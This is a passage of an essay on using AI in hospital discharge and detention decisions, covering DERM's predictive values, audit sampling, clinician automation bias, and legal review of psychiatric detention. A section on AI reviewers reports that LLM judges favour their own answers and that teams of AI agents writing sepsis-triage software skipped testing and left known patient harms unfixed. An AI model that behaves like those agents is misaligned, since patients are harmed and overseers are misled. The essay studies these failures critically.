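Steadman describes four defendants with psychiatric histories who came to public attention in Albany, New York, in 1973 and 1974. Two were accused of killing someone after their release, one killed himself in jail, and one ranted at a court hearing. A local newspaper questioned whether the people running the state's mental health services were qualified. The newspaper could name these four men but could not name a patient whom the state had kept for years without need, and Steadman called the record of psychiatric overprediction "practically unblemished".

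An AI system trained to agree with those psychiatrists would have had the same unblemished record. It could also have repeated their mistakes at every hospital that bought it, leaving fewer places where a more lenient doctor might have released such patients and shown that they could safely leave.

### Two figures for DERM

A similar gap in the evidence helps explain why published figures for DERM differ so much. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cases a test clears that are free of the disease. *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) gives DERM an NPV of 99.8%, based on an NHS report covering more than 33,500 patients. Earnshaw and colleagues found an NPV of 85% (95% confidence interval 74% to 93%).

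The difference arises mainly because the groups contained very different shares of cancer. Earnshaw and colleagues calculated their figure from 353 lesions that dermatologists found worrying enough to biopsy, and about 42% of these were cancers. DERM labelled roughly 50 of the 353 as something other than cancer. About seven of those were cancers, which gives an NPV close to the published 85%.

Across the whole urgent pathway, only about 6% of referrals are cancers, so 10,000 lesions would include about 600 cancers. If DERM detected 95% of the cancers and correctly cleared 73% of the harmless lesions, it would miss 30 cancers and clear about 6,860 harmless lesions, giving an NPV of about 99.6%. DERM misses about one cancer in 20 in both groups, but its NPV is far higher when most lesions are harmless.

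For this reason, an NPV of 99.8% is less impressive than it sounds. Clearing lesions at random would give an NPV of 94%, because 94% of the lesions are harmless. Philpott also reports an NPV of 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person, but this lower figure favours DERM only if the two groups of patients had similar cancer rates and follow-up.

The 85% figure is not the error rate for autonomous discharge either. It seems to count the three cancers that DERM called actinic keratosis, though dermatologists at this hospital saw those patients anyway. It also comes from biopsied lesions, which are the hardest cases. Dermatologists' own diagnoses of the same lesions had an NPV of 88%, so the study does not show that DERM was much worse than they were at ruling out cancer.

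Missing outcomes can also raise the recorded NPV. Removing every harmless-looking mole would make little sense, so a cleared lesion usually counts as harmless because a dermatologist agreed or nobody later reported a cancer. In the example of 10,000 lesions, if only 14 of the 30 missed cancers ever came to light, the recorded NPV would rise from 99.6% to 99.8%. A small change in the NPV can therefore hide a large change in the number of patients with an undetected cancer, though this example does not mean that the NHS report missed half the cancers.

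### Checking a random sample of discharges

A second read of a random sample of the AI system's discharges lets a hospital estimate how many cancers or other dangers the system misses. The sample must be random because a hospital that checks only doubtful cases, or only easy ones, cannot apply the result to the rest.

Finding no mistakes in a sample does not mean that there are none. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

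(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 checks that find no errors, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. In 10,000 discharges, that would be up to about 100 patients sent home by mistake.

A sample of 300 can easily fail to reveal a serious problem. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, or 50 patients in 10,000, there is a 22% chance that all 300 checks will be clean. The hospital would need 1,500 checks without a miss to lower the upper limit on the miss rate to 0.2%. One miss in 300 checks would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

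Combining results from several hospitals gives a larger sample but can hide a problem at one of them. If 25 trusts shared 300 checks equally, each would carry out 12. Twelve clean checks at one trust are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 22%, which could arise if its staff take poor photographs. Combining results can also hide a problem in one group of patients, such as people with darker skin, who may make up only a few cases in the sample.

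These calculations also assume that the second reader would notice every mistake. If the reader notices only four out of five, the upper limit after 300 clean checks rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Still, checking 300 of 10,000 discharges would take only 3% of the work of checking them all, so a trust could keep most of the time that autonomous discharge saves.

### Following patients after they leave

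Linking records across hospitals can reveal harm that a second reader overlooked. If DERM clears a mole and a hospital in another region diagnoses melanoma in the same spot two years later, a link to national cancer records would connect the diagnosis to the discharge. For a patient sent home from a ward, the sign of harm might be an emergency visit elsewhere or a death certificate.

Linked records are slow to show harm that takes years to appear, and they cannot include harm that nobody reported. If an 81-year-old falls at home and tells only her daughter, the fall will not appear in any hospital's data. The MacArthur researchers found more of what happened to their patients by interviewing them and people who knew them, but interviews cost much more than matching records.

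### Examining the patients who stayed

Checking discharges and linking records can measure premature release, but neither covers patients who were never released. A hospital can learn something about these patients from differences between doctors. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to do this for judges, and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used the same approach to study bail decisions in New York City.

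Suppose two doctors see similar patients because a rota assigns them. One releases 95 out of 100, and the other releases 85. The hospital can use the AI system to pick the ten patients it would have held from the lenient doctor's 95 releases. Because the hospital knows what happened to all 95, it can count how many failures the system would have prevented and how many safe patients it would have kept. It can also compare outcomes for the remaining 85 with those for the stricter doctor's 85 releases. The method doesn't work if the hospital sends its most difficult patients to one of the doctors, and it can't be used to assess the five patients whom even the lenient doctor held.

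Someone has to examine those patients to learn about them. The hospital could choose 20 of the 100 held patients in the original example at random and ask outside clinicians to assess them without seeing the AI's estimate. If the clinicians judged every case correctly, they would find about 17 who could leave, but they would sometimes be wrong, as the New York psychiatrists were.

Shen and colleagues had similar evidence for their coma patients. For each patient without a usable outcome, three to five experts had independently estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. The researchers found that models with similar accuracy for patients with known outcomes could give quite different estimates for the others, and that bringing their own model closer to the experts' opinions generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. They treat these opinions as an imperfect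 guide and note that collecting them takes a lot of clinicians' time.

Unlike the coma patients, a detained patient can still go home. If the outside clinicians think release is safe, the hospital can release the patient with regular nurse visits and find out whether the clinicians were right.

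## Whether a clinician or a second AI is an independent check

A clinician who assesses a patient without seeing the AI's estimate cannot defer to it. More often, the clinician sees the estimate first. Operators still point to this clinician's review when someone questions a decision. UnitedHealth, for example, says that a physician makes every denial. Operators can also have a second AI system check the first.

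### What a check needs

An AI system lists the 81-year-old woman with the repaired hip as ready to go home. To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the system, such as how she climbs a step. Gathering it takes time and enough training to recognise an unsafe climb. The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the system, whether it advises discharge or a longer stay. Using that authority must not count against the reviewer, as it could for naviHealth's coordinators when they asked for more days than the software predicted.

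How often a reviewer overturns the AI's proposals does not show whether these conditions hold. Suppose an AI system proposes 500 releases, of which 10 are unsafe, and two reviewers each overturn 50. One picks cases at random and, on average, stops one unsafe release and 49 safe ones. The other examines the patients and stops eight unsafe releases and 42 safe ones.

Let *r*ᵤ be the share of unsafe releases that a reviewer overturns, and *r*ₛ the share of safe ones. The review adds information only if

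*r*ᵤ > *r*ₛ.

The random reviewer has an *r*ᵤ and an *r*ₛ of 10%. For the other reviewer, *r*ᵤ is 80% and *r*ₛ is about 9%. For a reviewer who signs everything, both are zero. The hospital does not know which releases were unsafe, so its log would show only the overall overturn rate, which is 10% for each of the first two reviewers.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

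Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected. Use was voluntary, and about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors with flawed advice would have done better alone.

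Experience makes clinicians less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions, but not enough to make them an independent check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A small randomised simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training strongly protected radiology residents against automation bias.

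These experiments contain far more AI errors than a good system would make. In a randomised trial of AI help for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Pathologists were less accurate after seeing its output in 32 observations (0.6%), and more accurate in a larger number. This is good evidence that an accurate AI system helps doctors overall, but weaker evidence about how well doctors catch its errors. Twelve of the 32 losses met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Those 12 are a tenth of the 120 observations in which the AI was wrong.

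Doctors can still rely wrongly on an AI's answer when they have to commit to their own first. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease. Each physician recorded an answer, saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own mistakes but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

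In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the study did not randomize the quality of the citations. Physicians whom the AI had already persuaded may also have read its sources more generously. Still, a discharge recommendation that cites the patient's chart would look well supported in the same way.

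*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared using AI for a first opinion with using it for a second. Doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

All these studies concern diagnosis. A release decision also depends on things a written case may leave out, such as who is at home, so a reviewer at the bedside has more to add than one who only reads the case.

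### How often staff depart from an algorithm

Catalonia's prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help decide which inmates may have leave or parole. Staff can change its rating, but the newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that they did so in only 3.2% of cases. That figure alone could mean that the tool is excellent or that staff are inattentive. Staff also answer the questions, up to 43 per inmate, from which RisCanvi calculates the rating, so they may settle some disagreements through their answers rather than by changing the rating. Reviewers can depart from an algorithm much more often, as the DERM second readers did when they overturned 39% of proposed discharges.

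The time spent on each case can reveal more than the overturn rate. The health insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of those it accepts for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis is not on the list, a company doctor signs the denial. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients made the same allegation in a lawsuit that year.

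At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. No one can open a patient's file that quickly, so if the figure is right, the doctors' signatures added nothing to the software's findings. Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI, and that the review happens after the patient has been treated. Reviewing after treatment makes a mistaken denial less dangerous than a premature release, but the objection that the doctor had no time to disagree still stands.

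Evidence from hospitals is scarcer. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations (58%) reached the final clinical documentation. Clinicians or other safeguards seem to have stopped the other 48, so the check had some value, but it let through more than half of the harmful advice.

Reviewers may defer to an AI's assessment even when they have time to question it. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, argue that psychiatrists may feel obliged to agree with an algorithm because it seems more objective, and may fear liability if they depart from it. In one of their hypothetical cases, an app flags a patient's dark joke on social media as a sign of suicide risk. The psychiatrist has separate evidence, because the patient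 says in person that they do not feel suicidal, but gives it less weight than the app's flag and starts the process for a compulsory evaluation. In another case, a patient asks an emergency department for help with suicidal thoughts and is sent away because a model rates their risk as low.

### Physicians who must authorise every plan

The most favourable evidence for human review comes from an experiment in which the AI could not give patients advice until a physician approved it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a Google system called g-AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 invented cases. g-AMIE interviewed the patient by text, then wrote a clinical note with a diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician read these alongside the full transcript and could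 edit them before either authorising the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

Two comparison groups did the same job as g-AMIE under the same ban on giving advice. One had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. The supervising physicians did not know whether a person or the AI had interviewed the patient.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
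|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Supervisor authorised the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If that held in practice, a physician could review five cases in the time needed for three consultations. An AI rater scored the first row by comparing each answer with the known diagnosis, but independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses above those of the other groups.

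The experiment shows that a supervised AI can outperform supervised clinicians at this task. It is less clear whether the supervision improved the AI's work. The supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The edits helped more when a person had written the note, perhaps because there was more to correct. The independent physicians also thought supervisors had failed to edit the notes appropriately in most cases.

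Vedadi and colleagues caution that the supervisors and the raters may have disagreed about what a good note is for. They also report that the supervisors wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate the case than the interface allowed, and that the comparison groups were not used to taking a history by text without giving advice. Most of the authors work for Google, which is another reason for caution. The experiment still met more of the conditions for a real check than most workplaces would, because the supervisors had the transcript, relevant experience and the power to refuse, and knew that the researchers wanted their honest opinion.

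### When the AI also wrote the notes

About 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes contained invented or mistaken details, a rate similar to that of the human groups (21% for the physicians and 14.3% for the others). In one case g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then cited its absence as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. The supervisors consistently corrected such details, which they could do because they had the transcript of what the patient said.

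A reviewer on a busy ward may read only the AI's summary. For example, a night nurse might write that an 81-year-old woman needed two people to help her out of bed, while the summary mentions only the physiotherapist's note from the previous afternoon, which says that she walks with a frame. If the AI then recommends discharge, even a careful, well-trained doctor may approve it, because the recommendation fits the summary and the summary omits the nurse's note.

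Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because nothing on the page looks wrong. They also seem to be common. Chen and colleagues replayed 300 hospital and teaching cases to AI systems one stage at a time and found that the systems' unsafe decisions were mostly failures to take urgent action or to keep considering other answers long enough. In one group of 96 heart patients, 55.2% of the runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one decision with potential for moderate or severe harm. A reviewer who checks only the final diagnosis would miss those decisions. Chen and colleagues give the example of a premature plan to send a high-risk patient home.

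Checking an AI's note against its sources also takes longer than reading it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Sentara's system, Regard, attaches citations to its drafts, which makes checking quicker. But the citations only point to what the AI used, so they would not lead the reader to the night nurse's entry.

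Clinicians can also influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the concern that a model may repeat a clinician's stated view as though it had reached that view independently. For example, a doctor under pressure to free beds writes "likely home tomorrow" in the chart, the AI reads the chart and lists the patient as ready, and the doctor takes this as confirmation. Each seems to have checked the other, although nobody has examined the patient again. Chen and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by giving the AI systems test results and other objective findings but never the clinicians' opinions.

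AI-written notes also matter if someone later disputes the decision. The family of a patient who fell at home might obtain a chart in which the summary, the risk estimate and the reasons for discharge all agree. An appeal panel could treat these as three separate pieces of support, even though one system produced all of them from the same incomplete reading. The log might also show that a doctor approved the note at 10:42. That proves someone approved it from the doctor's account, but it is little evidence of what they had read. To judge how much the doctor had checked, the panel would need the original observations, the AI's first draft and a record of what the doctor changed.

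### After the reviewer objects

A reviewer who disagrees with an AI system may send the case back instead of taking it over. Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 first errors that physicians had rated. The system fixed 24.8% of the errors when it was told only to reject its decision and reconsider, and 73.6% when it received a correction that named the problem, the right action and the clinical reason.

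New potentially unsafe decisions were more common after the fuller corrections (30.2%) than after the bare rejections (19.7%). So a reviewer has to know the right answer, explain it and then check the revised plan. A "reject" button gives a reviewer formal authority, but most errors would remain if the AI simply tried again.

### Models that judge their own answers

A second AI has some advantages as a reviewer. It can read a whole chart in seconds, it does not tire at the end of a shift, and managers cannot pressure it by threatening its pay. It could check every release for much less than the cost of a doctor's time.

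The cheapest version uses the same model twice, and recent medical research gives reason to distrust it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that US doctors had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, without being told which model had written which. The study measured favouritism as

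bias = (average rank from the other seven models) − (rank from the model that wrote the answer).

If the other models ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias would be two positions. Because every model ranks the same answer, a model that writes good answers is not counted as biased just for ranking them highly.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions in the ranking, including models whose answers the others ranked among the worst. Telling the models who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so it does not depend on labelling the answers. The bias was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients. One plausible explanation is that the same gap in knowledge affects both a model's answer and its ranking, which is the usual weakness of self-review. The comparison is with other AI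 models, not doctors, and a shift in ranking does not measure how many unsafe releases a model would approve.

*CLExEval* (2026), another medical study, found the same tendency in two older and smaller models. A specialised medical model gave its own answers an average score of 0.882, while other models gave them 0.786. Even the strictest AI judge in the study passed nearly half of the answers that the consensus had marked as failures. Chen and colleagues report that their AI judge and clinicians disagreed most about potential harm, which matters most when deciding whether to release a patient.

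Stronger models have the same weakness outside medicine. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests that the research group Epoch AI built from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better work by people. In a hospital, a reviewer with that preference would tend to favor the AI's draft over a nurse's note that contradicted it.

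### Different models, similar mistakes

Using a model from another company avoids self-preference in the narrow sense, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and in a hospital both models would read the same chart. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on general benchmark questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

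Shared errors can greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients who are unsafe to release, two AIs might each miss 20, or 10%. If the second AI's misses are unrelated to the first's, it will miss about two of the first AI's 20 and catch the other 18. But if 10 of its misses are among those 20, then 10 unsafe patients go home. The second AI's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a hospital cannot judge from a vendor's published figure how good a check it would be. The hospital would have to test both systems on the same patients and count the errors they share.

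Medical evidence shows that other models can be useful when they warn a person. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial of 72 doctors with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and the advice on three contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light signal. The rating was the average of ratings from three models from different families.

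The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effect of the signal from that of the benchmark figure. The researchers had also planted the errors, and a second model may find a planted error easier to spot than one it would have made itself. Even so, this is the best evidence here for using a second AI, though a doctor still made the decision.

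### Teams of AI agents

Adding AI reviewers can make each one less likely to act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated task with an obvious conflict between safety and money. AI agents had to write software that would decide whether to treat intensive-care patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or discharge them. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

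The agents had two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A single agent usually favoured safety more than a team in which one agent managed eight others that each wrote part of the software. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6.

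Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data or discover that it would harm patients, and those that discovered the harm were less likely to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Only about four points of that gap remained after accounting for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, so this part of the evidence is a form of self-review.

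Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making every agent responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the software, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. The lead restored much of the missing testing and repair, and the written requirements seem to have made the agents more cautious.

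This was a software task that used medical data, and all the agents were Claude models, so the numbers do not apply to a hospital. The finding about authority probably applies more widely. If one AI drafts the discharge summary, a second estimates the risk and a third checks the paperwork, each could do its part correctly without any of them assessing whether the patient should go home.

### When a check adds more than a signature

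A clinician adds information by learning something the AI did not know. For the 81-year-old woman, that could mean watching her get out of bed, phoning her daughter or reading the night nurse's entry. The clinician should do this before seeing the AI's recommendation where possible, though Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that forming a view first gives only partial protection. If the clinician instead reads an AI-written summary and approves it between other tasks, the approval adds almost no new evidence about the patient.

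A second AI adds information if it tends to fail on different patients from the first, and if its disagreement is reported to a person who can stop the release. Using a system from a different developer helps, but giving it different evidence may help more. For example, one system could read the notes while the other uses only vital signs and a movement sensor. Agreement adds almost no information when the same model rereads its own summary. A second AI also doesn't correct for the operator's interests if the operator has given both systems the same threshold.

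A hospital can estimate *r*ᵤ and *r*ₛ directly by slipping test cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue. If reviewers stop 16 of 20 unsafe test releases and 4 of 40 safe ones, they are telling the two apart. If they approve all 60, their approval of a real release is little evidence that it is safe. The test should also include patients whom the AI wrongly advises keeping, because a reviewer who worries only about premature release may stop every unsafe release and still agree to every needless detention.

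## Who can review a release decision now

A reviewer who works for the hospital may catch an AI system's mistakes, but a patient who disputes the hospital's own decision needs a reviewer who can overrule the hospital. The law usually gives detained patients access to one, and sometimes refers their case automatically. A patient whom the hospital wants to send home normally has to request a review, often within a day or two. In England, these patients have no quick appeal.

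### How strongly a US state must prove its case

US states write their own rules on civil commitment, which is detention in hospital because of mental illness rather than as punishment for a crime. *Involuntary Civil Commitment* (Rogers, 2023), a report for Congress, explains that the Constitution limits those rules. Patients have a right to notice and a hearing, and in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975) the Supreme Court barred states from committing people who were not a danger to themselves or others.

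In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother had asked a court to commit her son indefinitely, and the Supreme Court had to decide what standard of proof applied. The justices thought the standard in most civil lawsuits, that a claim is more likely than not to be true, was too low because a mistaken commitment hurts the patient more than a mistaken release hurts the state. They also rejected the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, since psychiatry is often too uncertain to meet it. They settled on "clear and convincing" evidence, which lies between the two.

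A standard of proof, like a hospital's threshold for release, reflects how bad a wrongful commitment is considered compared with a wrongful release. Under the ordinary civil standard (above 50%), the two count as equally bad. Courts have not put a number on "clear and convincing", but if it means 75%, a wrongful commitment counts as three times as bad as a wrongful release.

In *Addington*, the justices accepted a lower standard of proof than the criminal one partly because doctors and relatives would keep observing the patient and could correct a mistake. To that extent, the decision relies on the hospital reviewing itself. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a patient who cannot afford a lawyer or an independent expert has a constitutional right to one, though Rogers notes that many states provide these protections.

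### Reviewers from inside the institution

The Supreme Court has sometimes let an institution's own staff act as reviewers. *Parham v. J.R.* (1979) concerned children whose parents or guardians wanted to place them in Georgia's state mental hospitals. The Court decided that a staff doctor could approve the admission without a judge. The doctor had to look into the child's background, interview the child, and be free to make an independent judgment, with the authority to refuse admission. The hospital then had to review periodically whether the child still needed care.

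*Vitek v. Jones* (1980) concerned a Nebraska prisoner whom officials had moved to a mental hospital. The Court required written notice, a hearing at which the prisoner could learn the evidence and normally call and question witnesses, and written reasons from an independent decision-maker. The decision-maker could still be an employee of the prison or hospital.

*Washington v. Harper* (1990) was about forced medication rather than release, but it shows how much independence the Court required of reviewers. A prison in Washington State let a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official decide whether a prisoner had to take antipsychotic drugs, provided none of them was involved in his treatment or diagnosis at the time. The majority found this sufficient. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that staff of the same institution could not judge a colleague's decision impartially.

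All three cases involved public institutions, so the Court did not have to consider a hospital that earns more by keeping the patient. A reviewer whose bonus depends on length of stay would be closer to the judge in *Tumey v. Ohio*, who had a financial interest in a guilty verdict. A doctor who signs whatever the software proposes would probably not meet the conditions in *Parham*, which require the doctor to examine the child and be able to refuse admission.

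### A court that can order release

Article 5(4) of the European Convention on Human Rights lets anyone in detention ask a court to decide quickly whether the detention is lawful, and the court must be able to order release if it is not. The court may be a specialist tribunal, but it must be independent of the government and of both parties to the case.

In *X v. United Kingdom* (1981), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of a man who had been held in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital in England, after wounding someone. The Home Secretary released him conditionally in 1971 and recalled him in 1974. English judges could check whether the Home Secretary had acted within his powers, but not whether the man still needed to be in hospital. A tribunal could examine that question, but it could only advise the Home Secretary. The European Court found that neither review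 was enough, and Parliament then gave the tribunal power to discharge such patients.

The staff committee in *Harper* would probably fail this test if it were the only body reviewing a detention, because its members worked for the prison. A hospital's AI oversight board, or any outside expert who can only advise, would probably fail it too.

### What the English tribunal decides

In England, a tribunal of a judge, a psychiatrist from outside the hospital and a lay specialist can discharge a detained patient. Section 2 of the Mental Health Act 1983 allows detention for assessment for up to 28 days, and the patient must apply to the tribunal within the first 14. Section 3 allows detention for treatment for up to six months at first. If a patient held for treatment does not apply, the hospital must eventually refer the case to the tribunal.

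The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health services in England, publishes the results. The table uses figures from its report *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25*. "Restricted" patients have usually come through the criminal courts, and their doctors cannot decide alone to discharge them.

| 2024/25 | Section 2 | Other unrestricted | Restricted | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
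| Applications | 10,326 | 15,842 | 3,167 | 29,335 |
| Discharged by a clinician before the hearing | 3,662 | 5,652 | 9 | 9,323 |
| Discharged by the tribunal | 621 | 421 | 589 | 1,631 |
| Not discharged by the tribunal | 5,185 | 8,761 | 1,380 | 15,326 |
| Tribunal discharges as a share of its decisions | 10.7% | 4.6% | 29.9% | 9.6% |

The regulator's text gives a rate of 37% for restricted patients, but the figures in its table work out to 30%, the same rate as in CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2023/24*.

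Clinicians discharged almost six patients before a hearing for every one that the tribunal discharged. Preparing for a hearing may lead a psychiatrist to reconsider, because they will soon have to give reasons to someone outside the hospital. But many of these patients would have recovered and gone home anyway, especially those on a 28-day section, and the figures cannot separate the two explanations.

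### What the Mental Health Act 2025 changes

The Mental Health Act 2025 will give patients earlier and more frequent access to the tribunal. Patients held for assessment will have 21 days to apply instead of 14. According to Local Government Lawyer's *The Mental Health Act 2025*, the first period of detention for treatment will fall from six months to three, and cases will go to the tribunal automatically sooner and more often. The Act also raises the test for detention by requiring the hospital to show a risk of "serious harm" to the patient or someone else, according to Hempsons' *The Mental Health Act 2025*.

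Almost none of this is in force. Mental Health Law Online's *MHA 2025 information update* reported in February 2026 that the 21-day period had no start date. In *The UK Mental Health Act 2025*, the law firm Kennedys expects the first major phase in 2027. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, expects it in 2028 and thinks the whole reform will take about a decade. The UK Government's *Mental Health Bill Implementation Policy Paper* attributes the delay to the time needed to train enough clinicians and tribunal panels. Video hearings may help the tribunal cope with the extra work, and they have not changed its discharge rate so far, according to CQC.

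Under one change that did take effect, on 18 February 2026, the tribunal can now discharge restricted patients from hospital under conditions that still deprive them of their liberty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* links this power to a risk of serious harm to others. Some patients who would have stayed in hospital may benefit. But if the official figures count them as discharges, the tribunal's discharge rate could rise without anyone becoming free to go where they like.

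Since 6 April 2026, the Human Rights Act has also covered certain private care providers, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026*. This matters where a private hospital is paid for each day it detains a patient.

### Whether judges defer to psychiatrists

A hearing protects a patient only if the judge is willing to disagree with the hospital. Brooks (2010) argues in *The Tail Still Wags the Dog* that US judges rarely are. Brooks, a law professor, has represented patients in such cases and acknowledges that this work shaped the article.

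In the earlier studies that Brooks cites, judges agreed with the psychiatrist in 90% to 100% of cases. Brooks also collected data from hearings in New York, Florida and Illinois, where the rate of agreement was 86.3%, ranging from 66.6% in Queens, New York, to 100% in Dade County, Florida. The hearings lasted 41 minutes on average. In 55 of 76 hearings, the patient's lawyer called either no witnesses or only the patient. Brooks used counties where an observer could be found, so they may not represent the country.

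Brooks offers several reasons for this deference. Judges have little training in psychiatry, and many do not want to keep a sick person from treatment. They also risk the same bad publicity as psychiatrists if someone they release hurts another person. The testifying psychiatrist is often defending his or her own decision, yet the judge treats the psychiatrist as an expert rather than a party.

A high rate of agreement with the psychiatrist does not by itself show deference. If hospitals release patients before the hearing whenever the case for detaining them is weak, even a perfect judge would agree with the psychiatrist nearly every time. The English figures make this explanation more plausible, since clinicians there release thousands of patients between the application and the hearing. The English tribunal left the patient in detention in about 90% of the cases it decided, and ignorance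 of psychiatry cannot explain this, because one of its members is a psychiatrist. However, that member may share the habits of the psychiatrist who is testifying.

Brooks has more direct evidence that some commitments are unlawful, though it does not show how often this happens in court. In one experiment, 20% of the patients whom doctors recommended for commitment did not meet the legal criteria. One judge admitted to law students that he had committed people who did not meet the criteria, because he wanted them to get treatment.

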